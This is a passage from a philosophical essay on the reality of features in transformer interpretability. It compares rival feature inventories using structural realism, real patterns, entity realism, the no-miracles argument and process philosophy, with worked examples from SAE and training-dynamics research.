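The philosopher Donald Davidson compared the choice between such interpretations to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Dennett thought the differences could go deeper, since Brown and Jones make different predictions. But Davidson's comparison does fit some rival lists of features.

Suppose a network stores the position of each place in a city as x kilometres east and y kilometres north of the centre. The places are spread evenly over a disc, and later layers answer questions about how far each one lies to the east, north, north-east or south-east. One analyst lists two features, "east" and "north". Another lists "north-east" and "south-east", with the values

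u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

A place 3 kilometres east (x) and 1 kilometre north (y) can also be described as 2.83 kilometres northeast (u) and 1.41 kilometres southeast (v). Moving it another kilometre east raises x by 1, or u and v by 0.71 each. Both pairs of coordinates predict the same answers before and after the move, and neither is sparser.

An analyst who listed all four directions would predict the answers equally well, but couldn't change the four features independently, because setting any two determines the other two. Interventions therefore show that there are two independent quantities, but not which two directions to list. Real methods have the same problem. In the regions Shafran and colleagues fitted to language models, for example, rotating the ten local directions leaves the fit unchanged.

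### Fluids and atoms

Physicists often describe one system in several ways. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, discusses a sealed box of fluid that contains about 10²⁴ atoms. A full atomic description needs six numbers per atom, three for its position and three for its velocity. Fluid dynamics instead uses smooth functions for density, pressure and temperature. The atomic description includes no term for a fluid, but it would be absurd to deny that the box contains one.

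Wallace argues that a fluid is a pattern in what its atoms do, rather than just the atoms taken together. The atoms are scattered points while the fluid is continuous, and the clearest derivations identify the fluid with certain slowly varying parts of the atoms' distribution. Under a principle he calls Dennett's Criterion, whether such a pattern is real depends on how well theories that include it explain and predict. By this standard, a feature doesn't have to be a group of neurons to be real, just as a fluid doesn't have to be a collection of atoms.

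Wallace thinks this leaves open what we add by calling the useful patterns real, if every pattern exists in some sense. His answer is a form of structural realism, on which a theory in physics represents the world through its mathematics, and talk of objects and their properties is a helpful translation of that mathematics into ordinary language. For example, we could treat density as basic and get mass by adding it up over a region, or treat mass as basic and define density as the limit of mass divided by volume. The equations are the same either way, so there is nothing for physicists to discover about which is true. When two translations are equally good, we can use whichever suits the task.

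If we treat the city network the same way, the plane of positions and its effects on the answers are real, and "east and north" and "north-east and south-east" are two translations. The ten latents and the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts may be another such pair, though they match less exactly.

Wallace thinks a pattern needs more than usefulness to us to count as real. It is a mathematical fact that some quantities in the atomic theory change in a nearly self-contained way, so their present values predict their later ones without the remaining details. We could look for the same thing in a transformer by checking whether a few quantities at one layer predict their counterparts at a later layer. Schiffman's cores come close to this on the task of deciding who received the drink, since the early core predicted most of the change in the late one.

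In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's reliance on structure alone, because any collection with enough members has some set of relations with the required structure. The unrestricted alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues studied succeed for much the same reason. A structural realist about features therefore has to restrict which relations count, for instance to those that the network's own operations use. Wallace is tentative about applying his view outside physics, because other sciences depend more heavily on ordinary language. His caution is relevant here because, although transformers are mathematical objects, labels such as "harmful request" come from ordinary language.

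### Grammar without a circuit

Linguists have recently had a similar debate about grammar. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to commentaries on their article about language models. They hold that linguistic theory describes real patterns in how people and models use language, even if its categories correspond to no innate circuit in the brain and no circuit in a model.

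In their commentary, Nefdt and Ladyman asked whether these patterns belong to the language or to something in the head. They also suspected that the account had the relation between pattern and mechanism backwards. Dennett's best-known illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. Shapes called gliders move across the grid, although the rules apply only to single cells. In the game, a simple mechanism produces complex patterns, whereas grammar is supposed to be a simple pattern in a complicated mechanism.

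Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so probably no single state in the head corresponds to this belief. Attributing it to them still helps us predict what they will say.

This supports treating grammatical categories as real, but it weakens any inference from a category to a feature. If a model reliably chooses "is" or "are" to match the subject, there is a real pattern in its behaviour. The pattern would be real whether the subject's number lay along Schiffman's single direction, in the 147 latents from Pythia 70M, or in no compact part of the activations. Finding an internal state provides additional evidence about how the model produces the pattern.

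Another commentator, Millière, thought the original article undersold interpretability, which might reveal the algorithms that models learn for linguistic tasks. Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm but expect less clear-cut answers. They argue that neither brains nor large networks would have linguistic competence if it required a circuit that implemented a rule exactly.

### Using features as tools

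In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking gave a more practical reason to believe in things we can't see. Physicists looking for quarks measured the electric charge on a tiny ball of niobium, which they changed by spraying the ball with electrons or positrons. Hacking thought the best evidence that electrons are real was that physicists routinely used them to investigate something else. The physicists could disagree about the correct theory of the electron and still use electrons as tools.

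Some research on features looks similar. Ferrando and colleagues used their unknown-entity latent as a tool for studying attention heads, though they set it far above its natural strength.

Hacking's argument also gives us no way to choose between "east" and "north-east" in the city network, because adding either direction has reliable effects. Physicists can count electrons partly because electric charge comes in whole multiples of a fixed amount. Directions in activation space have no such unit, and we can add half of one or any mixture of two.

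Mace raises a related objection about neuroscience in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*. A manipulation may show that something in the brain has an effect, but current tools are too coarse to show exactly what. The tools for transformers are much more precise, since researchers can set every activation to any value. But the difficulty remains, because many directions near an effective one also work.

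### Would success be a miracle?

Another argument for realism starts from prediction. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. The argument also supports belief in the things those theories describe, such as electrons. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies it to neural networks twice.

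Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that predicts new data accurately plays a role similar to that of a scientific theory, so its success is a reason to think that its internal states correspond to things in the world. They make a similar argument about researchers' explanations of the network. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and the states it includes behave like representations when researchers intervene on them, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to be badly wrong. They conclude that we should be realists about features as variables of computation. They also hold that each network has a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned.

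The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for a representation. The activations must carry information about a property, the model must use this information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The last criterion rules out states that merely accompany a property. Ferrando and colleagues' known-entity latent seems to pass, because adding it made Gemma treat a non-existent player as a known one.

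Requiring an explanation to match every layer is also a stricter test than requiring it to match only the output. In the network that computes "exactly one of two bits" in two ways at once, either pair of hidden units is enough to predict the output. An explanation that mentions only one pair fails the stricter test because it doesn't account for the other pair's activations.

The two lists for the city network both pass this test, since they predict every activation exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that both lists describe one ur-explanation in different coordinates. That would preserve a unique explanation, but not a unique list of features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the best explanation depends on the theory researchers start from and on what they want to use the explanation for. For example, anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and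 linear. They also quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision.

How much a successful prediction supports an explanation also depends on how often wrong explanations succeed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate explanations are right, and a test passes 95 per cent of the right ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 95 right explanations and 495 wrong ones pass, so only 16 per cent of those that pass are right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a probabilistic version of the no-miracles argument that avoids this base-rate fallacy, but applying it requires some estimate of these numbers. Experiments with randomised networks and dictionaries suggest that wrong explanations pass some of the current tests quite often.

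The clock algorithm for modular addition has been offered as an example of an explanation that fits well at each layer. Later researchers kept the rotations but revised the account of how the MLP combines them. The philosopher John Worrall discussed a similar case from physics. Augustin Fresnel used a theory about an elastic ether to derive successful equations for the reflection of light. Physicists later abandoned the ether but kept the equations. Worrall concluded that a theory's success is a better guide to structure than to the nature of the things that have that structure. The clock case fits this view because the rotations survived the revision.

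### Finding the same vehicle again

Some philosophers think that what a brain state represents depends partly on our purposes, but that the state itself, the vehicle, is real. Mace argues that these philosophers need to explain when two vehicles are the same. Scientists usually trust that something is real if they can find it again at other times, with other tools and in other subjects. But to find a pattern of neural activity again, they first have to decide which similarities matter.

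Researchers can make active neurons glow green to identify the group involved in a memory. The memory's physical vehicle might be the neurons' positions, their connections to one another or the places they send signals to. Even if neuroscientists agreed on one of these, they would still have to decide which neurons belong to the group and how strongly a neuron must fire to count as active. No two brains have the same neurons and connections, so the vehicle can't match exactly from one brain to another.

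Better tools don't obviously help, because researchers would judge a tool by whether it found real vehicles, and would decide whether vehicles were real by whether a good tool had found them. SAE researchers face the same circular reasoning when they have no independent list of features to check a dictionary against.

Mace finds that neuroscientists solve the problem in practice by coarse-graining, or ignoring some of the variation. They average over trials, smooth spike timing or treat a whole region as one unit. To say which details they may ignore, she adapts four conditions that Nicholas Shea proposed for artificial networks in 2007. For Shea, a type of vehicle should capture how the network performs its task, leave out the particular weights and activations, be shareable by different networks trained on the task, and help explain why the network succeeds on new examples. Shea's candidates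 were clusters of hidden activations, much like those in Clark's reply.

Counting two latents as a match when their cosine similarity is at least 0.7 is also a form of coarse-graining. It lets researchers compare dictionaries, but it could merge two vehicles that the model uses differently or separate two that the model uses the same way. Mace concludes that coarse-graining is good scientific practice, but finding the same coarse pattern again doesn't show that the brain uses it as a vehicle. A realist would need a theory of which properties matter for the task.

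That conclusion may be too strict for transformers. Researchers can alter the details that a matching rule ignores and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't change over a wide range of inputs, they have some justification for ignoring those details. But the test covers only the inputs and behaviours they examine, so a different task could still require a finer matching rule.

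### Several kinds of vehicle

Most of these arguments assume that a network has only one kind of vehicle for content. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, sees no reason to expect this. He compares networks with natural languages, in which words refer to objects and whole sentences can be true or false. He thinks that directions in transformers carry some content and distances between activations carry more, because attention heads compare activations with one another. Content in a model's weights is a separate matter from content in its activations.

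He also distinguishes several formats. A representation is nominal if relations among the vehicles don't correspond to relations among the things they stand for, as with the numbers that some models give to the tokens in their vocabulary. It is analogue if similar vehicles stand for similar things, and structural if the network also has an operation that uses the relations among the vehicles. The curve for character counts is structural because attention heads compare positions along it. GPT-2's circle of weekdays is analogue, but the model does poorly at weekday arithmetic, so we have little reason to call the circle structural.

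A dictionary of directions would therefore be incomplete even if every entry were correct. But it isn't obvious how to count distances. Ten activations have 45 distances between them, and these can differ from one attention head to another. In the line-breaking heads that Gurnee and colleagues studied, directions that were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream became almost parallel. A list of every distance for every head would be very long, and the activations and weights already determine everything on it. It seems better to count only the relations that affect what the model does, although the list then depends on which behaviour we want to explain.

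Mallory originally required each vehicle to have a different content, but he has accepted Corey Maley's argument against this condition. He now allows two vehicles to stand for the same thing as long as the mapping preserves the relevant relations, so near-duplicate latents could be two vehicles for one content.

### Neighbours in a continuous space

According to holistic theories of meaning, a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to other words. Grindrod and his co-authors had argued in earlier work that language models capture meaning in this way. On their account, two models represent a word similarly to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if the models have different dimensions. They meant this to answer Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore's objection that holists have no stable notion of similarity to apply across different systems.

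Features seem to offer an alternative. The meaning of "king" might consist of features for being male, royal and a leader, whatever words are nearby. Grindrod doubts this, partly because of a problem Fodor raised. If the meaning of "red" contains "coloured" as a part, something should be left when we remove that part. But whatever distinguishes red from other colours already seems to imply being coloured. Variable feature strengths add another difficulty, since it is unclear what it would mean for a king to be half as royal.

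Grindrod argues that holism survives the discovery of features, provided they are countable. Otherwise there is always a third direction between any two, so no feature has a nearest neighbour. But being countable in the mathematical sense is not enough. The fractions are countable, since we can list them all in a sequence, yet there is another fraction between any two. Features must also have gaps between them to form a network of neighbours.

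An SAE dictionary provides such gaps, but they change with the dictionary's size. In Bussmann and colleagues' story model, the latent for female words gained a new neighbour when "Lily" got its own latent. If a feature's identity depends on its neighbours, enlarging the dictionary changes the existing features. A holist could reply that the relevant neighbours are those in the model, not those in a particular dictionary, but this assumes that the model has a definite set of features, which the different dictionaries gave us reason to doubt.

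### How many correct lists?

The accounts differ in what they require of a feature and in whether they allow more than one correct inventory.

| Account | What it requires of a feature | More than one correct inventory? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional discreteness (Ramsey, Stich and Garon) | A separate state that can have an effect while similar states have none | No, at a given level of description |
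| Real patterns (Dennett) | A place in a description shorter than the full data | Yes, even if the inventories disagree about particular cases |
| Structural realism (Wallace) | A place in the best description of a structure at some scale | Yes, across scales and when descriptions are equally good |
| Entity realism (Hacking) | Reliable use as a tool for producing other effects | The argument doesn't rule it out |
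| No miracles (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | A role in an explanation that predicts every layer | One ideal explanation, which may have several descriptions |
| Re-identification (Mace) | The same function and relevant similarities in different settings | Yes in practice, unless a theory settles which similarities matter |
| Plural vehicles (Mallory) | Content in a form that the network's operations can use | Yes, since one network can have several kinds of vehicle |
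| Holism (Grindrod) | A distinct place among separate neighbours | Only if they preserve the same neighbours |

Two equally correct inventories may not be equally useful to someone checking a model for danger. Suppose the city network does something harmful whenever a place lies more than 2.5 kilometres to the north-east. A place 2 kilometres east and 2 kilometres north meets this condition, since u is 2.83. An auditor with the list "north-east, south-east" could find the problem by checking each feature separately. An auditor with the list "east, north" would have to check combinations, because neither feature exceeds 2.5 there.

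Feature inventories with different errors carry a further risk, because one of them could omit a dangerous case. In the bar-code example, Brown treats 10 per cent of the dots as noise and Jones treats 5 per cent, but their descriptions compress the picture about equally well. Similar compression therefore doesn't show that two inventories omit the same cases.

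## Is a feature better described as a process than as a thing?

The process view treats the activity that sustains a feature as more basic than the feature itself, while a feature can count as a real pattern whatever sustains it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Philosophy*, the wider tradition starts from the premise that being is dynamic, while most Western metaphysics has described the world as a collection of static individuals.

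Few if any philosophers have applied this tradition to the features of transformers. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) uses structuralist philosophy to classify learned representations, and *Transforming Agency* (2024) asks what whole language models are and whether they are agents. The steps from organisms to transformers are therefore inferences that process philosophers didn't draw.

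### Organisms, whirlpools and enzymes

Dupré and Nicholson (2018), in *A Manifesto for a Processual Philosophy of Biology*, argue that living things are processes that stay stable for a time. One of their main examples is metabolism, since a person survives because the body keeps replacing its material. The cells lining our stomachs last about five days and red blood cells about four months, and the body replaces its whole skeleton each decade. An adult replaces roughly 8 per cent of their protein every day. If the replacement were random, about 8 per cent of today's protein would be left after a month.

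Dupré and Nicholson imagine an alien who identifies things by their material parts and meets two dogs, one living and one robotic. When the alien returns a few years later, it recognises only the robot.

Things can still exist on the process view. We can treat a process as a thing if it is stable on the timescale of the events it is involved in. An enzyme is stable for as long as it takes to speed up a reaction, and an animal is stable for as long as it takes to reproduce, although neither lasts forever. Whirlpools and flames are processes too, and we can count them. So features could be countable even if the process view is right. The fact that features change doesn't show that the process view is right.

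Describing features as processes rather than things changes which facts need explaining. We then need a reason when a feature stays the same, rather than when it changes.

Dupré and Nicholson also think that a process is identified more by what it does than by where it is, which can make counting difficult. *Buchnera* bacteria live inside aphids, make nutrients that the aphids can't produce without them, and have lost so many genes that they couldn't survive elsewhere. Dupré and Nicholson argue that whether we count one individual or two in such cases often depends on our theoretical or practical interests. We face a similar choice with the near-duplicate latents in Pythia 160M, which fired on different words but had almost the same effect.

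### Simondon on individuation

*Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) describes a related idea from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who wanted to start from individuation, the activity that forms individuals, instead of from complete individuals. For Simondon, an individual is a metastable phase in a longer transformation. It resolves some of the tensions that produced it, but others remain and can change it or break it up.

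Weinbaum and Veitas give the example of two people arguing. The points they have settled give their relationship some structure, and the points still in dispute could lead to further agreement or end the conversation.

In Simondon's account of metastability, individuation can change the landscape of possible states itself, including the number of variables and the relations between them. Metastability therefore involves more than slow movement between stable states, such as a ball rolling from one dip to another in a fixed landscape.

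*About time*, in Radical Philosophy, objects to Simondon's contrast between his view and Aristotle's because Aristotle's individuals can change too. Socrates can dye his hair and still be Socrates. A defender of the object view could similarly say that a feature remains the same feature when its direction changes. Dupré and Nicholson would ask what stays the same, because they doubt that a frog's egg, tadpole and adult share any interesting property beyond being stages of one life cycle.

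### How directions form during training

A model compares its final vector h with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. During training, each example changes these stored vectors. In plain gradient descent, the changes are

correct next token: +η(1 − p)h

any other token: −ηqh

where η is the learning rate, and p and q are the probabilities that the model gave to those tokens. Suppose "Paris" comes next in 30 per cent of the cases where the final vector is h, and the model gives it the probability p. On average, these examples pull the vector for "Paris" towards h by 0.3(1 − p) and push it away by 0.7p, leaving out η. The two balance when p is 0.3. Every example still moves the vector, but the movements cancel, much as an organism keeps its form while its matter changes.

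*Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows these stored vectors through training with a single dictionary. Matching separate dictionaries for each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one stage of training) would raise the same problems as matching dictionaries from different seeds. The paper's method instead approximates the vector of token v at checkpoint c as

uᵥ(c) ≈ b(c) + zᵥ₁d₁(c) + zᵥ₂d₂(c) + …

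The strengths z stay the same across checkpoints, while the offset b and each direction d can change. A feature emerges as its d grows longer and decays as its d shortens. The study classifies features as persistent, early-decaying or late-emerging.

A persistent feature here could keep the same group of tokens while its direction changes completely, rather like the living dog. But the method guarantees this kind of identity by holding the strengths fixed. If a feature gradually shifted from one group of tokens to another, the dictionary would have to represent it as one feature that decays and another that emerges, and we couldn't tell from the dictionary whether they were two features or two stages of one.

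*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies a similar method to activations from three checkpoints and finds linguistic features that emerge, persist or vanish. To compare two checkpoints, it divides the length of a feature's direction at one checkpoint by the sum of its lengths at both. If the length is 0.5 at the earlier checkpoint and 1.5 at the later one, the later checkpoint's share is 0.75. It also estimates how much removing each feature would affect the model at each checkpoint, because a long direction can have a small effect. Some features kept changing after the model's performance had levelled off.

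Most of the important structure may form early in training. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that features in Pythia 160M and 410M appear, disappear and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1 per cent of training than afterwards. About 50 long-lasting features, called carriers, are largely settled by the end of that first 1 per cent. Early firing patterns distinguished future carriers from other features in four out of five cases, before the features' directions had settled.

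However, if the factor of 40 compares average rates, about 70 per cent of the reorganisation still happens in the remaining 99 per cent of training. By the end of training, 64 per cent of active features had joined a hierarchy around the carriers. So the carriers look fairly thing-like for most of training, while the features around them continue to form.

### What lasts between layers

Within one forward pass, a feature can persist without later layers maintaining it, because the residual stream keeps whatever a layer writes until a later layer cancels it. This seems to favour describing features as things rather than processes, but a feature can have the same value at two layers even if the layers between them changed it. Suppose its value is 3 after layer 5 and 3 after layer 20. The layers in between may have written nothing along its direction, or some may have subtracted 4 and others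 added 4 back. Only the second case resembles metabolism. Researchers can distinguish the two by listing what each module contributed along that direction.

Even if no layer removes a feature, later layers may need to reinforce it, because rescaling weakens it as the rest of the vector grows. If the vector triples in length, those layers have to add twice the feature's original reading to keep it equally strong after rescaling.

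The token clusters in the particle model are closer to what process philosophers mean by a process, because attention holds each cluster together. In some cases, it does so over more layers than any realistic transformer would have.

### Renewal in a growing context

With causal masking, a model's representations of earlier tokens don't change as it processes later ones. The model computes activations for each new token, partly from what attention retrieves from earlier tokens. If a topic seems to persist for several pages, the model has therefore produced a series of similar activations. The earlier text and the new words keep renewing this pattern, which may last for a few tokens or a whole conversation. The reversals of the factuality probe suggest that a conversation can also replace one such pattern with another while the weights stay the same.

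Luo and colleagues tested whether a feature's past activity contains useful information. They took an ordinary SAE's reconstruction of an activation and added a contribution from the latents that had been active a fixed number of tokens earlier. They fitted the size of each latent's contribution, then measured how much of the reconstruction error the addition removed on new text. Past activations helped to reconstruct later ones by supplying information missing from the original SAE.

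This supports including time in the description of a feature, as Lubana and colleagues also recommend. They note that neuroscientists, whose work on sparse coding inspired SAEs, have similarly argued against treating neural computation as the work of independently firing features. But Luo and colleagues' test used a fixed dictionary, and only the strengths of its entries varied. Someone who thinks features are discrete objects could accept the result and say that the same features become active at predictable times.

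### The weights don't need renewing

The process view is harder to apply to a model that nobody is using, because its weights can sit on a disk for years and still produce the same features when someone runs the model again. Dupré and Nicholson's own example illustrates the problem. You can leave a typewriter in an empty loft for ten years and then use it again, but if you leave a hamster there, "you will not have a hamster for very long". A trained model seems to be like the typewriter in this respect.

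One reply is that the process view only requires a thing to be stable on a given timescale. Training formed the weights and further training can change them, but they stay fixed while the model answers a question, so we can treat them as things for that purpose. Dupré and Nicholson also point out that DNA lasts only as a sequence, which cells preserve by copying the molecules and correcting errors. Companies likewise copy a model's weights from one machine to another, so the numbers outlast any particular piece of hardware.

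But a cell has to maintain its DNA, while a disk in a drawer can hold the weights without any activity. The reply is therefore better at explaining how the weights came to exist than why they continue to exist. The best version of the process view would separate a feature's occurrence, which happens only while the model runs, from the disposition to produce it, which the weights store. This distinction is sensible, but someone who thinks of features as lasting dispositions can accept it too.

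Fixed weights also limit how far Simondon's account applies. While a model is in use, the weights determine how it will process every possible input, so the activations move through a landscape that training has already shaped. Weinbaum and Veitas would call this self-organisation rather than individuation. A defender of the account could answer that the landscape differs for each token, because the earlier tokens determine what attention can retrieve. That is true of a single token, but the function from the whole text to the output stays the same. Training is a better example of individuation because it changes that function.

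### Exact states and continuous processes

A digital model passes through a finite series of exact states. It has one definite list of numbers after layer 10 and another after layer 11, with no layer in between. Dupré and Nicholson hold that processes are continuous and that dividing them into discrete episodes misses what is dynamic about them. If they are right about all processes, a transformer's computation is not a process.

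Computing in discrete steps doesn't necessarily rule out describing a feature as a process, because not all process philosophers require continuity. Alfred North Whitehead, the best-known of them, built his system from indivisible units he called "actual occasions", which is one reason Dupré and Nicholson distance themselves from him. Gliders in the Game of Life also show that a pattern can keep its form from one discrete step to the next while different cells make it up. The continuous variation of electrical currents in the hardware is not relevant here, because researchers define features by the model's numbers and the same model can run on different hardware.

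Knowing a state exactly doesn't determine how to divide it into features either. The activation (1.2, 1.6) is exact, but we can write it as two features or as one. So the objection counts against a continuous version of the process view, but leaves open whether the units depend on activity.

### Does the process view predict anything new?

A pattern theorist can accept nearly everything in these replies. Dennett's compression criterion applies equally well to a record of changes and to a single picture, and Wallace's patterns already include quantities that evolve in a nearly self-contained way. Calling the activity more basic therefore seems to add little.

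Dupré and Nicholson don't see much difference between saying that the world consists of processes and saying that "process" is the best concept for understanding it. They think that if the concept works, we have as good a reason as we can expect to believe the metaphysical claim. In his BSPS review of *Everything Flows*, the book their manifesto introduces, Adam Ferner calls this way of arguing one of the project's more controversial features. A critic could say that a concept can be useful without any metaphysical claim to support it. For transformers, the most convincing defence of the process view is that it leads researchers to look for whatever maintains a feature, which they might otherwise ignore.

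Two models with identical weights and architecture give the same output probabilities for the same text, even if training formed their features in different orders. Anything we could predict about a finished model's behaviour from the history of its features therefore also follows from its weights. In practice, nobody can work out all of a large model's behaviour from its weights, so knowing how its features formed could still be useful.

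The experiment on carriers in the Pythia models comes closest to a test. Removing the carriers across several layers at once did far more damage than removing the same number of other features. Methods that measure the effect of one feature each time it fires didn't detect this difference. This favours using life histories, but the carriers may fire more often than other features. If so, a fixed dictionary that recorded how often each feature fires might have identified them too.

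A fairer comparison would give one group of researchers a fixed dictionary listing each feature's frequency and effects, and another group the same dictionary plus each feature's history. Both groups would predict which behaviours survive fine-tuning. If the histories didn't improve the predictions, the process description would have little practical value for this task.

Fine-tuning could also show whether features need continued training to survive. Suppose that weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.01 per cent at each step. Without updates to restore it, a weight would fall to 37 per cent of its original size after 10,000 steps and to 5 per cent after 30,000. Researchers could fine-tune a model on text that never uses a particular feature and see whether the feature fades at about this rate. If it lasted much longer, they would need to check whether the same weights were being maintained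 because other features use them.
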